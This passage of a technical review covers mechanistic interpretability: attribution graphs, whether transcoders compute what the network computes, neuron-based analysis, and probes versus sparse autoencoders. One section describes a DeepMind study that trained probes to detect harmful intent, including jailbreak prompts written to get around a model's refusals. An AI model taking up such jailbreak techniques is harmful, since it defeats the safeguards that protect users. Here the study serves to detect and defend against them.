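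Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and chose latents by the words they promote, so this method could have missed a plan that the model stores in some other form. The final experiment avoids this problem by not using a transcoder. Jacopin took the residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme and copied it into the first poem. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. If these models store a plan at the line break, it has almost no effect on the rhyme.

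These results fit Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion that planning grows with model size, but the evidence for long-range planning in poems still comes mainly from one commercial model, whose transcoder is not public. The largest Qwen3 model they traced has only 14 billion parameters, so the Qwen3 results don't show what much larger models can do.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the examples they published are among the successes. The most serious gap is that the graph takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

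Sometimes the graph leaves out the step that most needs explaining. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not that an attention head found it by attending to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had already worked out that mechanism in small models by other methods. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given three possible dates for the end of the Second World War and chose option B, the graph traced the answer to the letter B beside 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, but they had to search for them separately.

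The usual interventions don't explain the attention patterns either, because Ameisen and colleagues keep them fixed during those as well. Hanna and Ameisen needed extra experiments to show that latents for "near the end of a line" make Qwen3 attend to the end of the previous line, where it finds the rhyme. Explaining attention is harder than explaining an MLP layer because the score between two tokens depends on both of them. With 100 active latents on each token, there are 10,000 pairs of latents to consider for each head. In their multi-group overview, Lindsey and colleagues mention an extension of attribution graphs that covers attention, but nobody had reproduced it on open models at the time.

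Error nodes are another gap, because they have no incoming edges and nobody can label them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, and the same is probably true of many prompts whose responses a safety researcher would want to explain.

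The graph also omits inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that are active by default, and latents for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know that the "can't answer" latents are off and what turned them off. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for latents that were active on only one of the two. This works when the researcher already suspects which contrast is relevant, but tens of millions of latents are inactive on any prompt, and there is no established way to find the few that matter.

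## Checking whether a transcoder computes what the network computes

An attribution graph shows some of its gaps, such as error nodes, but it doesn't show whether a transcoder has learned the wrong mechanism. Transcoders are trained to match a layer's outputs with few active latents, and there may be several ways to do that. A faithful transcoder also computes those outputs in the same way as the layer.

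### Right outputs, wrong method

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of an unfaithful transcoder. The layer it imitates takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two latents per number can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made a single input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that responds to p as a whole and outputs p, although the layer processes p like any other input. It memorised p because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three.

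Such a latent could compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to each of the first three outputs. On p this gives 1 in all three places, which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent gives 0.9 in all three places.

Olah thinks this problem matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so a poor description may be hard to use but not mislead anyone about the computation. With an ordinary transcoder, the problem is limited because each layer's estimate has to match the real model's output after a single step. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and the example shows only that the problem can occur.

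### What each check can detect

In the example, unexplained variance is zero on p, so it can't detect the memorised latent there.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the predictions of the original model with those of the replacement model:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the replacement model's. If the original gives "Austin" 90 per cent and one other token 10 per cent, and the replacement gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. Identical predictions give zero. KL ignores errors that don't affect the answer, but it still compares only outputs.

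The usual scores for attribution graphs have the same limitation. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer entirely through latents, not error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from latents or tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for its cross-layer transcoder, about 0.04 and 0.01 above a per-layer one with the same number of active latents. A memorised latent would raise both scores, because it leaves less error to correct. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the adjusted replacement model matches the original exactly on a prompt because it freezes the attention patterns and adds back the errors, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder computes what the network computes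 either.

Comparing Jacobians comes closer to testing the method. A layer's Jacobian is a table of derivatives, Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output. For a transcoder, it is the sum over active latents of

d eᵀ

where e is the latent's encoder vector and d its decoder direction. In the absolute-value example, the layer's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, if we look only at the first three numbers. The memorised latent's Jacobian has ones in all nine places. Treating each table as one long vector, their cosine similarity is 3/(√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58, although the outputs match perfectly.

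Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians during training, and the memorised latent disappeared, though some of the others became slightly rotated. But a perfect match may not be the right goal for a real model. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the layer's Jacobian contains one large component for the concept that is present and nine small ones for concepts that are not, and a good transcoder should leave out the small ones.

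Retraining with a new random seed can expose latents that depend on the starting weights. It would not expose Olah's memorised latent, because p appears equally often in the training data for every run. A researcher could expose that latent with an intervention, by making the same change in the original and the replacement and comparing the results. Changing one number in p would be enough in this case.

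### A language model with known units

For a real model, nobody knows the correct answer that these checks are meant to approximate. In their *Sparse Transformer* work, Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Its units are known, so they can be compared with a transcoder's latents. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, but only the eight most active can fire on each token.

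This constraint made the neurons easier to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 86.6 per cent of the time about which texts activated it, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the constrained one reached 66.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from limiting how many neurons could fire.

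They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder (an angle of about 45 degrees) and 0.465 for the SAE (about 62 degrees). The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 1 per cent compared with 3.8 per cent for the SAE.

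The design favours the transcoder in one way, because the layer works exactly as a transcoder does, taking weighted sums, keeping the largest few and adding up the matching vectors. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the SAE's assumptions also hold exactly, since every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. The SAE also has the easier task, because it receives the output it has to reconstruct. When they changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them, so that the transcoder no longer matched the layer exactly, the transcoder still scored higher. With four active latents, for example, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

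These variations answer part of the objection, but every version of the transcoder still computes each latent from one weighted sum and a threshold, as the layer's neurons do. The experiment is good evidence that a transcoder recovers sparse neurons better than an SAE does, but it can't show how well a transcoder recovers computations that a layer spreads over many neurons. Recovering those was the original reason for building transcoders. An average error of 45 degrees is also large, given that the researchers had set the transcoder's width and sparsity to the true values, which people studying real models have to guess.

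### Latents that copy neurons

In ordinary models, many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this by comparing the latents of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the layers the transcoders imitate.

These models use gated neurons, whose value is φ(g·x) × (u·x). Shabalin and Piotrowski show that this value is strongly positive mainly when the input points roughly along g + u, and strongly negative mainly when it points roughly along g − u. They therefore count each neuron as two units, each with its own input direction. A latent counts as a copy of a unit if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity with that unit of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test.

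Copies make up a small share of the latents in most dictionaries but a large share of the activations. With the looser threshold, they were 6 per cent of latents and 58 per cent of activations two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, and 37 and 83 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. With the stricter threshold, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranged from 14 per cent in Qwen 3 1.7B to 59 per cent in Gemma 3 4B. A copy is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the layer studied most closely, the typical copy fired about a third as often as its neuron.

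On that layer, the Jacobian of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's own Jacobian. The copies alone also gave about 0.3, and the remaining latents alone gave about 0.05. Across six transcoders for larger and smaller Gemma 3 models, the remaining latents stayed near 0.1, except in the last few layers. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active latents, gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder did.

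Most of the agreement between transcoder and layer therefore comes from latents that duplicate something the layer already has. The other latents may still be meaningful, because Jacobians describe only the effects of tiny changes, and a latent might correctly predict what happens when a whole concept appears or disappears. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this. But if the other latents described real steps in the computation, we should expect them to add more to the agreement than they do.

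The evidence from KL divergence is weaker. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and passed the result through a trained linear map. This model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models built from transcoders, even though its unexplained variance was much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, and the transcoders were not trained to do this.

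A comparison between two of the paper's transcoders avoids this problem. One started with encoder vectors taken from neurons and the other with random vectors. The first had more unexplained variance, 0.209 against 0.195, but a lower KL divergence, 1.16 against 1.29. The two measures can therefore rank transcoders in opposite orders.

### Which latents return in a second run

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as stable if the other run had one with a similar encoder and decoder. These are the results for TopK transcoders with 64 active latents:

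| Latents in the transcoder | Stable | Copies of neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The number of stable latents levels off near 22,000, close to the 20,480 units in the layer if each of its 10,240 neurons is counted once for each sign. The table only partly supports the interpretation that transcoders find the neurons and little real structure beyond them. At the largest width, fewer than half the stable latents are copies of neurons, so the two totals are close partly by coincidence.

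The plateau also depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 latents had 67,000 stable ones, of which only about a fifth were copies. Nobody has explained what the other stable latents are. This matters because Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU.

Differences in how the two types train may partly explain this. In the TopK transcoder, latents that don't copy neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so two runs with different starting points will produce different latents. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents moved far from their starting directions. The TopK latents may therefore be unstable as much because their training was incomplete as because there was no structure to find.

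A transcoder's initial weights can also make it appear to agree with the network. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders of a TopK transcoder at neuron directions, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. The encoders had mostly stayed close to their initial directions during training. A match between a latent's weights and a neuron's is therefore stronger evidence when the transcoder started from random directions.

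### Removing the latents for addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski used an intervention to test whether copies matter to the model. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a space of just 16 dimensions. In a public transcoder with about 131,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write substantially to the same space. They subtracted these latents' contributions from the layer's output and measured how often the model still added correctly:

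| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 close copies of neurons | 75.2% |
| The 63 copies, at twice their strength | 43.7% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

The paper's main text attributes the drop to 30.6 per cent to removing the copies, but that figure comes from removing all 87 latents. Removing only the copies lowered the result by 19 points. The other 24 latents had no noticeable effect on their own, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training, but removing them along with the copies lowered the result by another 45 points.

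The model may tolerate losing part of the signal and then fail quickly once too little is left. Doubling the strength of the intervention on the copies also caused a steep drop, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the 24 latents carry some of the same signal as the copies, whether or not they correspond to separate steps in the model. The latents have some effect on the model in either case. Removing random directions from the same 16 dimensions would show how much of the effect depends on these particular latents.

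### What transcoders add to neurons

Using 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that transcoders are clearly better than neurons at detecting pairs of words, such as "social security". But the results varied greatly between transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, the best latent activated most strongly on the right pair about 76 per cent of the time. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 per cent for a transcoder with nested training and 2.6 per cent for a plain TopK one, although both were about equally good at separating texts with the pairs from texts without them.

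In another example, Gemma 3 4B was prompted to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active on the word, but none represented red alone. One also responded to "transparent", another responded to colours in general, and the third responded to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents that responded only to the word "red" in their strongest examples, and each latent's direction was roughly a weighted sum of a few neurons' directions. One latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the first neuron's direction and 0.85 with a combination of four neurons' directions.

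This transcoder combined several ambiguous neurons into one clear unit, as transcoders are supposed to do. But it is a single case that Shabalin and Piotrowski chose for study, and they are unsure whether the model itself uses "red" as a unit or whether "red" is merely convenient for the transcoder. On the same prompt, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had only copies of the three neurons.

### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

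Cross-layer transcoders can depart more freely from the model's method, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to all the later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests this on a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d.

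The first layer computes four intermediate values:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, the first is 1 and the second is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer adds all four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is 1 only when both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Four latents in the first layer were each active for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. Another four handled the cases in which a pair was equal. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder also matched the outputs perfectly, but it had to use latents in the second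 layer.

The sparsity penalty encourages a single latent to write to several layers. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of all the latent's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a latent has one decoder vector of length 1, adding a second of the same length raises the total length only to √2 ≈ 1.41. Two separate latents with one such vector each would have a combined length of 2.

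One online commenter argued that faithfulness matters only if an unfaithful circuit makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. A better answer is that an intervention would affect the two circuits differently. If a researcher erases the four intermediate values before the second layer reads them, the original network's answer is always no. In the transcoder's version, the first layer has already written the answer, so erasing those values doesn't change it.

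The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in nearly the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, contributions accumulated steadily through the model. The two kinds of Gemma transcoder came from different groups, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. Lange and colleagues also describe latents in a per-layer transcoder that respond to varied prompts and can steer the model, but have no counterpart in the cross-layer one.

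In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that latents that resembled neurons less wrote a larger share of their output to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. We would expect this if transcoders often add cross-layer connections that the network doesn't have, but Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result preliminary.

A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes a shortcut. The direct path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be partly due to this bias. The evidence for the intermediate Texas step is stronger, because the bias makes such steps less likely to appear, and replacing Texas with California changed the answer. The penalty may be hard to fix. Another commenter penalised each layer's decoder separately in Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

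### Reading neurons directly

If so many latents copy neurons, a researcher might do better to skip the transcoder and study the neurons directly. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training, introduces no reconstruction error, and can't substitute a different method of computation for the model's own. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated neurons for two reasons.

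Some earlier studies compared SAE latents with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which have no special status, instead of with the neurons inside the layer. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses singular or plural verbs, and they needed about a hundredth as many neurons as output coordinates.

Earlier studies had also estimated each unit's importance with a noisy method that averages gradients over several altered inputs. Arora and colleagues instead held the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given text, as in an attribution graph, and took a single gradient. With this change, neurons did as well as the same number of SAE latents. To test a group of neurons, they set all the others to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200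 neurons preserved nearly all of it.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment without a transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These formed the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Altering each group changed the answer, except for the "state" group. The close match with Haiku is less surprising because they selected the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. A test on 50 questions about state capitals is more convincing, because changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

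Shabalin and Piotrowski studied conversations in which Gemma 3 27B expresses growing distress as a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They identified 41 neurons related to apology and distress and multiplied their outputs by −4. The share of conversations that another model rated as highly distressed fell from 66 to 31 per cent, while scores on two general tests stayed the same.

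Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, make a broader case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLP layers. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in these layers to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they recovered 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

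### Weak activations, early layers and other models

Most of this evidence concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of neurons work best in those ranges. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons also did worse relative to transcoder latents when weaker activations were included. Weak activations may each have little effect but still matter in combination.

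The 95 per cent figure can also mislead because, as with probes, many of the flagged cases may be false alarms when positive cases are rare. If a neuron were strongly active in one passage out of 100, and its description led to the wrong answer for 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't, only about 16 per cent of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

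Neurons seem less useful in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that early layers represent many concepts through combinations of a few neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to single concepts. The newer results are consistent with this. In attribution graphs for nine transcoders, copies of neurons made up at most 33 per cent of the latents in the first third of the model and usually 40 per cent or more in the last third.

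Neurons are also weak at detecting word pairs, at least in ordinary models. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons, which may help. In Gemma 4 26B, the best expert neuron's strongest activation fell on the right word pair 20.1 per cent of the time, close to the result for the nested transcoder for Qwen 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that mixture-of-experts models can have half as many neurons as a typical transcoder has latents. They advise against training transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out training them on mixture-of-experts models.

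It is unclear how far any of these results generalise. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results cover base models with up to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text, and Arora and colleagues' Dallas experiment covers one model. Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary story models had neurons that were hard to describe, even when the models had many neurons. Those models were tiny and had no gated neurons, so the type of layer or the scale of training may explain the difference.

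For now, a researcher using a transcoder should repeat the analysis on the most active neurons, using as many neurons as latents. If the neurons explain the behaviour equally well, the transcoder hasn't improved the explanation and may have introduced a wrong mechanism. If the explanation depends on latents that don't copy neurons, the researcher needs stronger evidence from interventions on the original model.

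### The dispute over superposition

Some of these researchers also question why neurons looked unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while about 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job.

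Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but now thinks the paper's evidence for superposition was misread. The paper described a circuit that seemed to spread a car detector across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. When Cammarata retrained the same image classifier with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

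Cammarata suggests instead that a neuron starts with one pattern and spreads to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things. If so, a smaller network should have neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than for arbitrary mixtures.

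Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate an 8,192-neuron layer of their Sparse Transformer. Each neuron in the smaller layer was an arbitrary mixture, drawing most of its activity from about 150 neurons in the larger one. One combined neurons that promote names of body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon". So compression can produce the kind of neuron that superposition predicts. But the experiment doesn't show that real models end up the same way, because the smaller layer had to copy thousands of existing units, while a real model's training also determines which concepts it learns.

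Even if every neuron had a single clear function, the residual stream would still contain superposition. An MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap. Readable neurons would weaken the case for transcoders, which describe what happens inside the layer. But researchers would still need a probe or an SAE to separate the overlapping directions and find which concepts are present in the residual stream.

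## How the methods compare on practical tasks

A researcher looking for a concept in the residual stream can use either a probe or an SAE. If someone can label the concept in advance, the probe clearly does better in experiments. There is less evidence about concepts that nobody has thought to label, and few of the experiments include transcoders.

### Detecting a known concept

There is good reason to expect the probe to do better, because its training adjusts every weight to separate the labelled examples, while an SAE's training favours whichever latents most reduce the average reconstruction error. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 10,000, and missing it adds 1 to the squared error on that token. A latent for it lowers the average error by 0.0001. A latent for a minor distinction that lowers the error by 0.05 on one token in 100 reduces the average by 0.0005. The SAE will therefore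 learn the minor distinction first, even if the researcher cares more about the rare concept. A researcher training a probe can avoid this problem by including the rare concept in half of the training examples.

An SAE computes its latents from the same activation that an ordinary probe reads, so the latents can't contain any extra information, but they might be easier to learn from. If one latent matches the concept, a few labelled examples may be enough to identify it. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights to estimate and may fit coincidences in the training data. An SAE should therefore be most likely to help when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test data differ from the training data.

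Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested these conditions on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

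If a researcher tries many SAE probes on each task, some will beat the baselines on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on separate validation data for each task, and only then looked at its test score. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

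SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average results under harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the training labels, but found no meaningful improvement at any setting. In the flipped-label tests, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were wrong too and could not be used to choose a method.

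They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered texts, such as translations. Logistic regression generally handled the altered texts better. On a task of detecting mentions of a living room, one latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The latent responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would have hidden this limit, because that concept applies in any language.

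An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on a random sample of their tasks. It raised the rate at which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the baselines still used only the last token. Adding a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to lowered the rate to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE more of the text.

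*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more credible.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a more abstract concept, harmful intent in a user's request. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals, and some harmless ones contained harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

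An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the final test. No single SAE latent could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. These also worked on new prompts of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the final test. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

The small number of latents was only part of the problem, because the SAE had also discarded information about harmful intent. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, it too did significantly worse on the final test than a probe on the original activation. They don't know why the SAE lost this information. The model may have no single representation of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many narrower concepts and the SAE is working as designed. Or the model may have one that the SAE failed to learn.

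The SAE did help in one way. Its latents showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before comparing the methods. Without this help, the linear probe might have learned the formatting and done worse.

An SAE may still make a better classifier in some cases. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) mentions a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse when all the text was in English. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a classifier only a slight advantage, so a poor result for SAE probes is weak evidence that the latents are wrong. But probes also beat SAE latents on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where the true concepts are known. A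 researcher who has labels has little reason to start with an SAE.

Neither study of language models tested transcoders.

### Readable units

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared how easy SAE and transcoder latents are to describe. They trained SAEs on the outputs of MLP layers and transcoders on the same layers, using the same text and number of active latents. They also trained skip transcoders, which add a linear path. They had a language model describe about 500 latents of each kind and scored the descriptions by detection. They also replaced the layer's output with each tool's estimate and measured how much the original model's prediction loss rose.

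| Model | Active latents | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 72.7% | not tested | 83.8% | 0.49% | not tested | 0.43% |
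| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | not tested | 79.4% | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | not tested | 79.6% | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Both kinds of transcoder had more readable latents than the SAE wherever they were tested. Their descriptions also stayed accurate at weaker activations, where SAE labels often fail. But only skip transcoders had a lower prediction loss than the SAE. Ordinary transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did on Pythia 160M, the only model in the table with scores for them, which is not surprising because the SAE has the easier task.

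Some of these figures are probably noisy. Doubling the number of active latents should make a transcoder more accurate, but it raised the loss from 1.23 to 1.46 per cent. The difference in detection on Gemma 2 2B is only 3.8 points, and van der Ben and colleagues found that changing the collection of texts moved average scores by about 3 points. Here both tools were scored on the same texts, and skip transcoders scored higher on every model, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

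More readable latents were not much better for classification. Classifiers trained on a few latents at a time did about equally well whether the latents came from SAEs or skip transcoders, though skip transcoders were slightly ahead in later layers. Absorption was also similar, but those measurements were noisy. The transcoders' similar performance is perhaps surprising, because their training doesn't require them to preserve information that the layer doesn't use.

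Paulo and colleagues recommend replacing SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders. The scores support this when the goal is a list of readable units for one layer. The case is weaker for tracing a computation, because nobody can label what passes through the linear path and these scores can't detect a memorised shortcut of the kind Olah built. The recommendation also doesn't cover the residual stream, where most SAE research takes place.

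### Changing what a model does

Steering is another way to compare the methods. If a direction really represents coffee, strengthening it should make the model write about coffee while the text stays coherent.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, made an early comparison on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They treated every tool as an encoder that turns an activation into a list of strengths for named features, and a decoder that turns the list back into an activation. To steer with an SAE, they set the chosen latent to a multiple of the largest strength in the list and decoded the result. To steer with a probe, they added a multiple of its weight vector to the activation.

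The tests also included the logit lens, which compares an activation with the vector of every token in the model's vocabulary and lists the tokens that the activation already makes likely. Because the entries are tokens, nobody has to work out what they mean. The tuned lens does the same after applying a learned linear adjustment to the activation.

The test used ten simple topics, such as chess, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them. A language model judged whether the text was still coherent. Bhalla and colleagues compared edits that moved the activation by similar amounts. The two lenses did better than SAEs and probes. With every method, edits strong enough to work tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of them.

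This result is a poor guide to abstract concepts because the topics were words and short phrases, which suit a method whose units are tokens. Decoding the whole edited list also adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the model. Adding only the latent's direction, as people now commonly do, avoids that error. Bhalla and colleagues report that AxBench, a separate steering benchmark published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, gave similar results. Smith and colleagues list AxBench among the negative findings on SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues did not test transcoders.

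SAEs have had some success with narrow concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which, when labelled data were scarce, ablating SAE latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) more effectively than baselines did. But they also cite one in which SAE latents were worse than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Smith and colleagues consider the first case somewhat contrived, because regular expressions are easy for an SAE to represent.

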